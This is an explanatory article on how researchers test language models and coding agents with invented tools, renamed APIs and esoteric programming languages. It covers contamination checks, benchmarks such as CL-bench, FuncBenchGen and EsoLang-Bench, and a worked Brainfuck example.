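# Invented tools, fictional APIs and unfamiliar programming languages in tests of language-model agents

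## What are tests with invented tools and languages, and why are they used?

Tests with invented tools and languages evaluate language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher gives the model a tool, interface or programming language that is absent from its training data or rare in it, along with a written description and a task that requires using it. The aim is to distinguish adaptation (working out how to use something new) from recall of the training data.

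One task in *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,899 tasks by domain experts, gives the model documentation for version 4.5.2 of the "SkyNet Logistics Drone Fleet SDK". This software development kit (SDK), a package of functions for programmers to build on, covers authentication, navigation, payload and safety. The model acts as an operator's assistant and must turn plain English requests into strict pseudocode, give its reasons, and use only functions in the documentation. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a compliant alternative. A user then asks for drone D-998 to carry hazardous material to Sector 4, urgently and in gusting wind, and insists on getting round the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that isn't in the documentation.

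Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the override because it was undocumented, but still failed the task. Its alternative left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation makes mandatory, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four points on the marking list, but scored zero because CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every point.

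The drone SDK appears to be invented, but not everything in the collection by Dou and colleagues is. Experts made up some of the material, altered real content for some, and chose niche and very recent documents for the rest.

### The parts of such a test

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given, which is called the prompt. Training ends before the test begins, so the model can get new information only from the prompt and from the results it receives while it works. In-context documentation is a description of a tool or language that stays in the prompt throughout the test.

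A tool is a function or program that a model can call with arguments to get a result. An API, or application programming interface, is the published definition of such functions' names, arguments and return values. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools and reading the results before deciding what to do next.

By that definition, the drone test does not involve an agent. The tested model writes one answer, and a language model, GPT-5.1, marks it against the list. (Dou and colleagues had people check 100 of GPT-5.1's verdicts and found more than 90% accurate.) No drone software runs the answer, so a wrong call produces no error message, and the tested model gets no chance to notice its mistake and recover. Tests of agents provide this feedback by running the calls.

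Documentation can be detailed or sparse. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test built on functions recently added or changed in real Python libraries, divides it into four parts: the function's name and signature, which lists the arguments with their types and default values; working code examples that use the function; a plain-language description of how it behaves; and the source code, where available. A model given only the name and signature has to work out much more than a model given a working example.

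### Recall and adaptation

A model can answer a question on familiar material correctly either by working out the answer or by reproducing it from its training data. For example, if a test asks for a Python program that sorts a list, a model that reproduces one of the many such programs in its training data gets the same mark as a model that works out the steps.

The worst case is contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reviews some of the evidence from outside tool use. Zhang and colleagues compared models' results on GSM8k, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, with their results on GSM1k, an uncontaminated counterpart. Some models did better on GSM8k, by up to 8%. Gupta and colleagues changed the order of the answer options in MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination, and accuracy fell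 by as much as 13%. Even these largest effects are limited, but they show that part of a score can come from something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure, and readers cannot tell from the score alone how large that part is.

Keeping the test items secret would not solve the problem for tools, because a new task can still use functions the model has seen many times. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, argue that tests with standard API names in effect measure memorised knowledge. A model hardly needs documentation for a function named `read_file`. Their own test gives familiar system tools meaningless names such as `fn_x9`, so its tools are renamed, not invented. One can object that any decent interface has informative names, and that reading them well is a skill, not cheating. Toh and colleagues partly concede this by calling their scrambling a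 worst case. But researchers still have to remove the names to find out what a model does without their help.

The difficulty is greater still with programming languages, because the training data contains so much Python. Some researchers therefore use esoteric languages, which were designed as puzzles, jokes or experiments rather than for practical work. The earliest known deliberate example, according to Esolang wiki's *Esoteric programming language*, is INTERCAL, which Donald R. Woods and James M. Lyon designed in 1972. The two most popular, Brainfuck and Befunge, both date from 1993. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change what the cells hold. It has no direct way to write a number, so the simplest way to store 46 is to type 46 plus signs. Sharma and Chopra set the same 80 problems in Python and in esoteric languages. The top models solved all of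 them in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language. Although these languages are rare, they were not invented for the tests. People have been writing Brainfuck for over thirty years, and some of what they wrote is surely in the training data.

A more direct way to check for recall is to remove the documentation. Dou and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks with the documentation. From memory alone, it solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks.

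Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes *CL-bench* as a measure of learning from context, not recall. The 0.9% result is good evidence that the benchmark does not measure recall, but it is harder to establish that it measures learning. Removing the context shows that the model needed it, but not how the model used it. A model that had understood the rules in the context would fail without it, and so would a model that had only found the right line and copied it.

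The 23.7% may also understate how well GPT-5.1 understood the material. More than a third of its failed answers contained format errors, which may have little to do with understanding. Every model's solving rate also fell as the documents grew longer. Dou and colleagues had no human participants, so nobody knows what a careful reader would score under the same all-or-nothing marking.

### Invented words

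Psychologists used the method on children long before anyone used it on language models. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Jean Berko (1958) showed children a picture of one bird-like animal, called a "wug", and then two, and had them complete the sentence "There are two ..." with the missing word, "wugs". Her first-grade group consisted of 26 boys and 35 girls, aged from five and a half to seven, and she also tested a younger group. Other made-up words called for other endings. The plural of "gutch" is "gutches", with an extra syllable. Berko chose which rules to test by starting from the 1,000 most frequent words in first-graders' vocabulary.

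The children said "wugs". Nobody had ever used the word in front of them, so they could not have memorised it and must have formed it by a rule. The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don’t Know About Plurals* quotes an interview from decades afterwards in which Berko, who later published as Jean Berko Gleason, said that "young children do have rules".

A child who says "wugs" in this experiment is applying a pattern she picked up from hundreds of ordinary nouns to a new word. The experiment does not show that she could learn a new way of forming plurals from a single explanation. Similarly, once an agent finds out what a file-reading function with a nonsense name does, it can use what it already knows about reading files. A tool that behaves by unfamiliar rules is harder to use because the agent has to learn the rules as well.

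*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a small task in which the model reads the definition of a made-up word and then has to use the word in a sentence. One of the words was "Gigamuru", supposedly a Japanese musical instrument. GPT-3 mostly produced sensible sentences, but the paper gives only a handful of examples and no score. The task is now mainly of historical interest, as an early example of the form later tests take, in which the prompt describes something that does not exist elsewhere and the model has to use the description. It is also an easy task, because a model that can write about one musical instrument can write about another.

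Three years later, the same kind of test was being done with code instead of words. *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (2023) gave models descriptions of the functions in VisProg, a real programming library that was new at the time, and had them write programs with it. Models could perform well even when the prompt contained no example of how to call the functions. The paper also tried teaching models a new programming language using only a description of its keywords.

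### Obstacles and fallback scripts

Another reason to invent tools for tests of agents concerns how agents handle obstacles. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to book a flight, finds nothing suitable through the booking API, and must try other carriers' APIs. If the agent succeeds, it is easy to conclude that it understood the problem and found a way around it.

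The detour may instead be a fallback script, a stock response to failure that the model learned in training, such as retrying or switching to another tool. A language model's training data contains an enormous number of failing programs and repairs, so the model may have seen a particular tool fail many times, together with what programmers did about it. The distinction doesn't matter to the person who wants the flight as long as the script works, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do when it meets an obstacle that no script covers.

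Such an agent would need to find affordances, a term the psychologist James J. Gibson coined for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A chair affords sitting, but it also affords standing on to change a light bulb, even if its maker never intended that. For an agent, an affordance is a use that an object or tool makes possible, whether or not anyone has described it. Suppose a drone SDK has one function that reports a drone's position and another that reports its battery level, and the position function breaks. A rapidly draining battery would still suggest that the drone is in the air. A manual is unlikely to mention this use of the battery function. If the SDK is invented, an agent that discovers this use cannot be repeating something written about that SDK.

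Wang and colleagues built a test whose tasks were meant to be new relative to the training data, so that models could not solve them with memorised behaviour. They used a program to turn the queries in Spider, a public collection of questions paired with database queries, into 4,450 functions. The functions are new, although the underlying queries are not. Each of the 830 test questions has at least two solutions that use different functions, so the environment can disable the first function the agent calls and still leave the task solvable.

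An agent cannot have memorised how an invented tool fails, but it may well have memorised how tools fail in general. For example, it may have learned to look for another service when one is unavailable, or to resend a request that times out, and these responses work just as well on a new tool. Testing an invented tool with an ordinary failure therefore rules out the explanation that the agent remembers the tool, but not the explanation that it remembers the kind of error. To rule out both, the failure would have to be unfamiliar too. A silent failure comes closer to that, because the tool returns a plausible but wrong result, with no error message to prompt a memorised response.

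What we can learn about a model from a test with an invented tool depends on three questions. The first is whether success shows that the model can learn a new tool or only that it has recognised an old one under another name. The second is how much the documentation helps, since a model given a nearly identical example has little to do but copy and adjust it. The third is what an agent does when the tool misbehaves in a way that its documentation does not mention.

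## How is an unfamiliar tool or language built, and how is its novelty checked?

Researchers get unfamiliar tools and languages in five ways. They take a real one that few people use, rename a real one that many people use, pick an interface released after the model was trained, have a program generate new tools, or write new rules by hand. All five methods leave some parts familiar to the model, and the meaning of a score depends on how much is familiar.

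### Tholl, a fictional tool

A small made-up tool shows what can stay familiar. Tholl keeps records in a ring, with one record on top, and has three commands:

- `turn(ring, n)` brings the record n places on to the top.
- `lift(ring)` removes the top record and returns it. The next record along becomes the top.
- `seat(ring, item)` puts a record on top.

Suppose the ring holds A, B, C and D, in that order, with A on top. `turn(ring, 2)` brings C to the top, and `lift(ring)` then returns C. That leaves D, A and B, with D on top.

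Tholl cannot have appeared in any model's training data, because nobody has built it. But most programmers would recognise it within a minute as a rotating list. Python's `deque` is one, and its commands `rotate`, `popleft` and `appendleft` correspond to `turn`, `lift` and `seat`. (`rotate` moves in the opposite direction, so `turn(ring, 2)` becomes `rotate(-2)`.) A model that has learned Python could translate each Tholl command, solve the problem with a `deque` and translate the answer back. Tholl therefore has only surface novelty, meaning new names or notation for a structure the model has already learned.

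Altered Tholl changes one rule, so that every `lift` also reverses the direction in which `turn` counts from then on. Given A, B, C, D again and the commands `turn 2`, `lift`, `turn 1`, `lift`, the original tool returns C and then A. Altered Tholl returns C and then B, because the first `lift` reverses the count and the second `turn` goes backwards from D to B. The command-by-command dictionary no longer works, since the right translation of `turn` depends on how many lifts came before it. Altered Tholl has structural novelty, meaning that its rules of behaviour are new and renaming cannot turn them into something familiar.

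Structural novelty is a matter of degree, because any new rule builds on old ideas. A programmer could build altered Tholl, for example, from a `deque` and a variable that stores the direction. Even a very original tool needs tasks that depend on its new rule. "Turn 2, then lift" returns C under both sets of rules, so a test with only tasks like that one would never test the new rule.

### Rare, renamed and recent tools

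Using a rare language takes researchers the least work, because the language, its manual and the software to run it already exist. Brainfuck is one example. A more practical one is TLA+, which engineers use to describe how a system may behave over time so that software can check the design for faults. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), models had to translate plain English into TLA+. At best, 26.6% of the results had valid syntax and 8.6% were correct. The paper attributes this to models learning how the notation looks without learning the logic behind it, and to larger models having a stronger tendency to use the syntax of mainstream languages.

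TLA+ differs from ordinary programming in its ideas as well as its notation, since it states conditions on a system's behaviour instead of listing instructions. Either difference could explain the low scores, which makes them hard to interpret. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because TLA+ manuals and examples are public and outsiders rarely know how many of them were in a model's training data.

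Renaming gives the researcher more control. To study how models handle companies' private libraries, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, renamed pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables of data, to "monkey". Its central object, the dataframe, became a "knowledgeframe". They made the same changes in 101 programming problems. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 18.88% of the problems in a single attempt with the original names and 1.47% with the new ones.

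The drop looks large, but Codex had to guess the new function names because the prompt contained only the problem and the opening lines of code, with no documentation. Zan and colleagues also gave CodeGen, a much smaller model, descriptions of exactly the functions it needed, and its score rose from 0.95% to 2.14%. Both models are now only of historical interest.

The new names also revealed much about what the functions do. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) lists `get_min` as the new name for `min`, and `convert_into_one_dim` as the new name for `flatten`, from the numerical library NumPy. The second is clearer than the original. A meaningless name such as `fn_x9`, of the kind Toh and colleagues used, removes that help but doesn't change the function's behaviour.

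Surface novelty is not always easy for models. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, wrote out formal rules for a cut-down version of the programming language C and asked models to predict what programs would do. In one variant they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. In another they replaced operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly anyone uses. Both variants kept the structure of the rules, so their novelty was only on the surface.

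Thimmaiah and colleagues tested eleven models on predicting a program's final values. Accuracy reached 90% under the normal rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed the symbols and made the programs more complex. To read a plus sign as subtraction, a model has to override a meaning that almost all of its training data supports, which it doesn't have to do with Tholl's neutral names. A large drop after renaming is therefore not evidence that the underlying structure was new.

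Researchers don't have to disguise an interface that is newer than the model's training data. Zan and colleagues also wrote 50 problems for TorchData, a real library released after CodeGen's training data ended in October 2021. *NovelAPIBench* uses newer interfaces on a larger scale, with software that compares the last version of each library released by December 2023 with a later one.

New functions in an old library usually follow its conventions, so a model that knows the library can often guess how they work. A new library also becomes familiar to later models. TorchData was new to CodeGen, but a model trained today has had years of TorchData code to learn from. A library's release date is only a rough guide to whether a model could have seen it in training, because open-source developers often work in public for months before an official release.

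### Tools generated by a program: FuncBenchGen

A program can avoid the problem of dates by making new tools whenever somebody runs the test. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, built such a program, FuncBenchGen, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its functions are invented. It works as follows:

1. The researcher sets the difficulty: how many functions the solution needs, how long the longest chain of dependent calls is, and how many irrelevant functions to add.
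2. The program draws a graph in which each point is a function and each arrow means that one function can use another's output. It starts with a chain of the chosen length that ends in the target, then adds the other required functions so that they feed into the chain. The graph has no loops.
3. It adds the irrelevant functions, or distractors. A connected distractor accepts the output of a required function but leads nowhere useful. A disconnected distractor has no link to the solution at all.
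4. It gives every function a random name, such as `func_yep`, and a one-line description of what goes in and what comes out. `func_yep`, for instance, takes a value of type "uxe", subtype "muw", and produces one of type "beo", subtype "dej".
5. The agent receives the list of functions, one or more starting values (say, that `mfmjsy` is 731) and the name of the variable it has to find. It never sees the graph.

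To solve the task, the agent can look for the function that produces the variable it wants, check which inputs that function needs, and work backwards until it reaches the starting values. Then it makes the calls in order. Maekawa and colleagues first linked functions by giving an output and the matching input the same variable name. That made the task too easy, so they switched to matching types and subtypes.

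Every value is a three-digit number, and a function returns the correct one only if it receives the correct inputs. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number without an error. The agent may make at most twice as many calls as the solution needs.

The seven models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, averaged over chain lengths and distractors.

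| Model | 5 functions needed | 10 functions needed | 20 functions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The graph's shape mattered as much as its size. On tasks with ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when nine of them fed directly into the tenth, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain had a depth between four and eight. Connected distractors reduced performance the most for most models.

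Smaller differences are less reliable. With ten required functions and no distractors, GPT-5 solved 28.9% of the tasks, which is worse than its average with distractors included, but that figure represents only 13 successes on 45 graphs. The paper also gives the maximum number of distractors as 20 in one place and 40 in another.

GPT-5 almost never called a function that didn't exist or supplied the wrong number of inputs. In 79.6% of its faulty calls, it used a value it had not yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong one. Maekawa and colleagues then had each function return, along with its result, a list of all the values the agent had found so far. The list only repeated information the agent had already seen, but GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required functions and connected distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Megagon Labs, where the research took place, describes the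 weakness as "brittle state tracking" in its summary, *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*.

FuncBenchGen therefore rules out recall of a particular tool about as well as any test can, but an agent has little to learn about each tool. Every function takes labelled numbers and returns a number with a different label. Passing one function's output to the next is ordinary programming, so the novelty is superficial, as in the original Tholl.

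Programs can also generate more elaborate tools. Wang and colleagues turned existing database queries into thousands of functions. In *E-Bench* (2026), software generates both the tools and the tasks, and agents must find hidden data and then change a database. The best of 11 frontier models averaged 73.79% over three attempts. The tasks are too different from FuncBenchGen's for that score to show progress since GPT-5.

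The paper also recommends *E-Bench* as a source of training data, which points to a weakness of all generated tests. A generator that produces endless new tasks for testing a model can also produce them for training it. After enough of this training, the type of problem would be familiar to the model even if each tool were new.

### Rules written by hand: CL-bench

Human authors can aim for structural novelty by writing a rule like the reversing `lift`. CL-bench is the largest attempt described here to have experts write such material. Dou and colleagues had them prepare 500 contexts, their term for the documents a model reads. The experts spent about 20 hours on each context, writing or assembling the material, designing the tasks and drawing up the marking lists.

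The fictional contexts include a complete legal system for an imaginary country, with its own principles and precedents, and an invented programming language with its own syntax and semantics. Other contexts alter real content, such as historical events, scientific definitions or technical specifications.

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) classed 184 of CL-bench's 500 contexts (36.8%) as fictional, 277 (55.4%) as public documents, 36 as modified public documents and three as unclear. They call this a rough, unofficial estimate, but it suggests that much less of the collection is fictional than the drone SDK might lead a reader to expect. One item on a CL-bench marking list requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, which was already public knowledge.

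Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, solved 9.0% of the tasks that Wu and colleagues grouped under public documents and 17.5% of the fictional or unclear ones. If memory of the public documents helped much, the model should have done better on those tasks. The tasks based on public documents may be harder, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Another possible reason is that someone who invents a rule has to spell it out, whereas a real document often assumes that its readers know the background.

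The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, second to GPT-5.1. Scores depended heavily on what the model had to do with the document. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, where the main job is finding and applying the right provision. Most scored below 15% on new mathematical systems. The average fell to 11.8% when the rules were not written down and models had to infer them from data or work inside a simulated environment.

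Newer models have improved only slightly on these results. The best model in Wu and colleagues' comparison, Tencent's Hy4-preview, solved 27.6% of the tasks, against 23.7% for GPT-5.1. Tencent built CL-bench together with Fudan University. The comparison doesn't include OpenAI's or Anthropic's 2026 models.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 10,000 similar generated tasks, based on reworded public documents. Its overall score rose from 13.7% to 24.6%, and its score on the fictional or unclear tasks rose from 17.5% to 32.9%. The model may have become better at learning from documents in general, but some of the gain may come from practice with this style of test, because the training tasks covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject categories and used similar marking lists.

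### Checks on novelty

The most common check is to remove the documentation, as Dou and colleagues did. GPT-5.1 then scored 0.9%, which shows that it could hardly ever produce a complete answer from memory. The score is much weaker evidence about partial memory, because an answer must meet every point on a marking list, and the average list has 16.6 points. A model with a 75% chance of meeting each point, independently of the others, would still solve a 17-point task less than 1% of the time. Real points are not independent, and GPT-5.1 surely didn't remember three quarters of an invented drone manual. But half of the collection may consist of public documents, and the model could have recalled a good deal of those and still scored 0.9%.

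Wu and colleagues used a finer version of this check to select their training tasks. A model answered each question with and without the document, and they counted the points each answer met. They kept a question only if the model met at least 60% of the points with the document and at most 30% without it, with a gap of at least 40 percentage points. They allowed some points to be met without the document because some depend only on the answer's format or tone. On the first try, 32.5% of the generated questions failed.

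Checking tasks one at a time can also mislead researchers, because a model may fail a task by chance. *NovelAPIBench* keeps a task only if three attempts without documentation fail. A model that solves a task on 30% of its attempts will still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Some of the tasks kept will therefore be ones the model could already solve some of the time, and its later successes on them will look like the effect of the documentation.

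A larger problem is that a model may fail without documentation only because the names are new. Nobody could use Tholl without being told that `turn` exists, so Tholl would easily pass this check. But a model given the documentation could recognise the rotating list and have almost nothing left to learn. Wu and colleagues report a similar real case. With no document in its prompt, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly. After they rewrote the standard with new names and numbers, it scored almost zero. The questions now depended on the document, but the document still largely described the old standard.

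Researchers can also search public code for uses of a tool. CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 tasks from *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), uses real functions from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and records how often each one occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. These counts are useful for comparing common functions with rare ones. They are weaker evidence that a function was absent from a model's training data, because developers may train on code, manuals and forum posts outside the collection. The counts also depend on names, so a search for Tholl's commands would find no Tholl programs and would miss every program that uses a `deque`.

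The opposite worry is that a task is impossible because the documentation leaves something out. FuncBenchGen avoids this by including a route to the answer in every graph. For CL-bench, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 17,502 requirements to their sources. It found 95.5% of them in the task or the context, and 71.6% were stated outright. Only 70 requirements, or 0.4%, could not be derived, and the remaining excerpts were too short to judge. Missing information can therefore explain few of the failures on CL-bench.

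If researchers can't trace the requirements this way, they can give the task and its documentation to a stronger model and keep the task if that model succeeds. But the stronger model may fill gaps from its own knowledge. If the Tholl manual didn't state which record comes to the top after a `lift`, a solver that recognised a rotating list would guess correctly, and nobody would notice the omission. If the manual for altered Tholl left out the reversal, the same solver would get the wrong answer. Researchers also lose any task that is too hard for the stronger model, including tasks that are hard because their rules are new.

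None of these checks compares the new tool's structure with what the model already knows. A researcher could make that comparison by giving a model both versions of Tholl, with equally complete manuals and the same tasks, all chosen so that the reversal changes the answer. The names would be equally new in both versions, so a lower score on altered Tholl would point to the changed rule as the cause, though part of the drop could come from the extra work of keeping track of the direction.

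## How well do models program in languages they have rarely or never seen?

In a test from May 2026, the best models could write only a few very simple programs in real but rare esoteric languages. In a June test, the best coding agent solved nearly every problem in four of the same languages. Both tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so a better model doesn't explain the difference. In June the agents could run their programs and see what went wrong, and the strongest wrote Python scripts that produced the esoteric code.

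### EsoLang-Bench

The problems in both tests come from EsoLang-Bench, which Sharma and Chopra published in March 2026 and revised in May. It has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. Adding two whole numbers is an Easy problem, computing a factorial is a Medium one, and counting the prime numbers up to a limit is a Hard one. In one Extra-Hard problem, people stand in a circle, every Kth person drops out, and the program must find who remains. Sharma and Chopra set the tiers by how hard each problem is in ordinary pseudocode, so an Easy problem may still be hard to solve in Brainfuck.

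Brainfuck is one of the five languages, and the other four have little in common with it or with one another:

- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and execution can travel across it left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions.
- A Shakespeare program looks like a play. Its characters are the variables, and their dialogue does the arithmetic. "A cat" is worth 1, and each adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is worth 4.

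The prompt contains the problem and roughly 80 to 140 lines of documentation, including some worked examples. A program counts as correct only if its output is exactly right in all six tests.

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 without tools or web access, and prompted them in five ways. In the simplest, the model read the documentation and gave one answer. The second added three solved problems to the prompt. The other three let the model correct its program up to five times after seeing the test inputs, the expected outputs and what its program had printed. In one of these the model worked alone, in another a second model call criticised the program in words, and in the last a planner, a coder and a critic shared the work. The critics made no measurable difference.

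The top score was 11.2% (9 of 80 problems), which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 by correcting its own programs. The best scores in the other languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. No model solved any problem above the Easy tier. Sharma and Chopra also gave each model eight attempts at every problem with only the documentation to work from. GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 5.0% with one attempt (pass@1) to 8.8% with eight (pass@8), but every model still scored zero in Whitespace.

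In Python, even Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed only one problem each, so the algorithms themselves were not the obstacle.

### A Brainfuck program, step by step

This program reads two digits and prints their sum:

```
,>,[-<+>]++++++[-<-------->]<.
```

Computers store characters as numbers. The characters "0" through "9" are 48 through 57. If a user types "34", the program runs as follows.

| Code | What happens | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
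|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads "3" into cell 0 | 51 | 0 |
| `>,` | Moves right and reads "4" into cell 1 | 51 | 52 |
| `[-<+>]` | Takes 1 from cell 1 and adds 1 to cell 0, until cell 1 is empty | 103 | 0 |
| `++++++` | Puts 6 in cell 1 | 103 | 6 |
| `[-<-------->]` | Takes 8 from cell 0, six times | 55 | 0 |
| `<.` | Moves left and prints character 55, which is "7" | 55 | 0 |

The subtraction in the fifth row is necessary because each digit includes an extra 48, and the sum should include that 48 only once.

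The program fails when the sum is 10 or more. If the user types "57", cell 0 ends at 60, and character 60 is "<". The real Easy problem is harder because its tests include "5 7", "-50 -25" and "999 1". The program has to skip the space, recognise minus signs, read numbers of several digits and print the result digit by digit. This takes one line in Python, but the Brainfuck program that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used to solve the problem in the June test was 24,500 bytes long.

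### Failures to compile and failures of logic

Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures by how far each program got. A compile error means the interpreter, which runs the program, rejected it at the start. A runtime error means the program started and then crashed. A logic error means the program ran to the end but printed the wrong answer, as the program above did when it printed "57".

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15–20% of the results were compile errors and 35–60% were logic errors. GPT-5.4 could write valid code and often had roughly the right algorithm, but it lost track of the current memory cell or sent execution the wrong way across the grid. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program started. Shakespeare programs, for example, had characters speak before introducing them.

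Sharma and Chopra attribute this split to the amount of training data. They say the models know the grammar of the less rare languages but can't translate an algorithm into them, and have never learned the grammar of the rarest ones. They measure rarity by the number of GitHub projects tagged with the language's name, but these numbers don't fit the theory. Befunge-98 has 86 tagged projects and Whitespace has 125, so by their explanation the models shouldn't have learned the grammar of Befunge-98 either.

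The split also differs between versions of the study. Sharma and Chopra reported on their March project page that 93.4% of errors in Befunge-98 and 59.2% of those in Shakespeare happened at runtime. If most faulty Shakespeare programs started running, the models had learned a good deal of the language's grammar. Different models or a different interpreter might explain the change, but the pattern is too inconsistent to support a theory about training data.

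Another problem with the score of zero in Whitespace is that some of the failures may have more to do with the format of the answer than with knowledge of the language. Sharma and Chopra explain that visible characters have no effect in Whitespace, yet they report that their interpreter rejected a program at the first visible character. Models often put a label or a few words of English around their code, and under this rule that was enough to fail. Ignoring the visible characters would not have fixed every answer, because the spaces between English words would still count as commands.

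### Do worked examples help?

Adding three solved problems to the prompt made little difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.505). If the examples had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. In an earlier abstract for the ICLR conference, they used the same p-value to draw the broad conclusion that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't enable genuine learning.

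The data are too limited for that. According to the study's results table, the five models together solved 26 problems out of 2,000 without the extra examples and 31 with them, a gain of 0.25 percentage points, not 0.8. The models failed almost every problem under both conditions, and those failures provide no information about the value of examples. Even if the examples had produced exactly those five extra solutions and spoiled none, a sign test, a standard test for paired results, would give p = 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

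GPT-5.4 solved 2 problems in Befunge-98 without the examples and 7 with them. The difference may be luck, since the model averaged about 4 in a separate run without the examples, but a gain that large would be useful if it is real.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of worked examples, because the ordinary documentation already contained some. The three extra examples came from the 80 test problems. In Brainfuck they were printing "Hello World", repeating a line and adding two integers, so a model could in principle have scored three points by copying. In Whitespace, every model scored zero even though its prompt contained three of the answers. Sharma and Chopra don't mention excluding those problems from the score. If those problems counted, either the models could not copy invisible text or something went wrong between the prompt and the interpreter.

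In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Michael Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on four rare languages, Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815, and found a clear benefit from including examples in the prompt. A model wrote solutions, people checked them, and the correct ones became examples in later prompts. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy, on two different sets of problems.

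Sharma and Chopra attribute the contrast to Pyth's similarity to Python. A model that sees a few Pyth programs can connect them with the Python it already knows, but it knows nothing comparable for languages that use a grid of characters or a row of memory cells. That is plausible, but the starting scores also matter. A good example can help a model solve problems it can almost solve already, and there are many of these when it starts at 51% but hardly any when it starts at 1%.

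### Coding agents with an interpreter

The March project page included results for coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, which could test its programs with an interpreter, solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, the highest score in any language at the time. Sharma and Chopra nevertheless presented the low scores as evidence of "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning".

The May revision more carefully describes the benchmark as a test of unfamiliar languages, although its title still contains "genuine reasoning". It no longer includes the results for coding agents, so people who read only the revision would take 11.2% as the limit of what models could do.

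A month later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six of the agents on the same 80 problems in a separate study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They left out the language Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in order, in one long session. It had a reference card for the language and a folder for saving files to reuse later. It could run its programs as often as it liked on inputs it made up. When it submitted a program, it learned only how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed. After three failed submissions, it had to move on to the next problem. This was stricter than the May test in one respect, because the models that corrected their programs in May could see the tests.

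| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| *GPT-5.4 without tools, best result in May* | *0%* | *2.5%* | *11.2%* | *6.2%* |

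(The last agent may not be Kimi K2.5, because the study's appendix gives its identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking".)

GPT-5.4 missed one of 320 problems. It cannot have learned the answers from EsoLang-Bench in training, because OpenAI released the model on 5 March 2026 and the first version of the benchmark paper is dated 10 March. Some of the easier problems, such as printing "Hello World", have well-known Brainfuck solutions, but knowing those would not be enough for an agent to solve all four tiers. Later models have almost no room to improve on this score, so the four languages can no longer distinguish the best agents.

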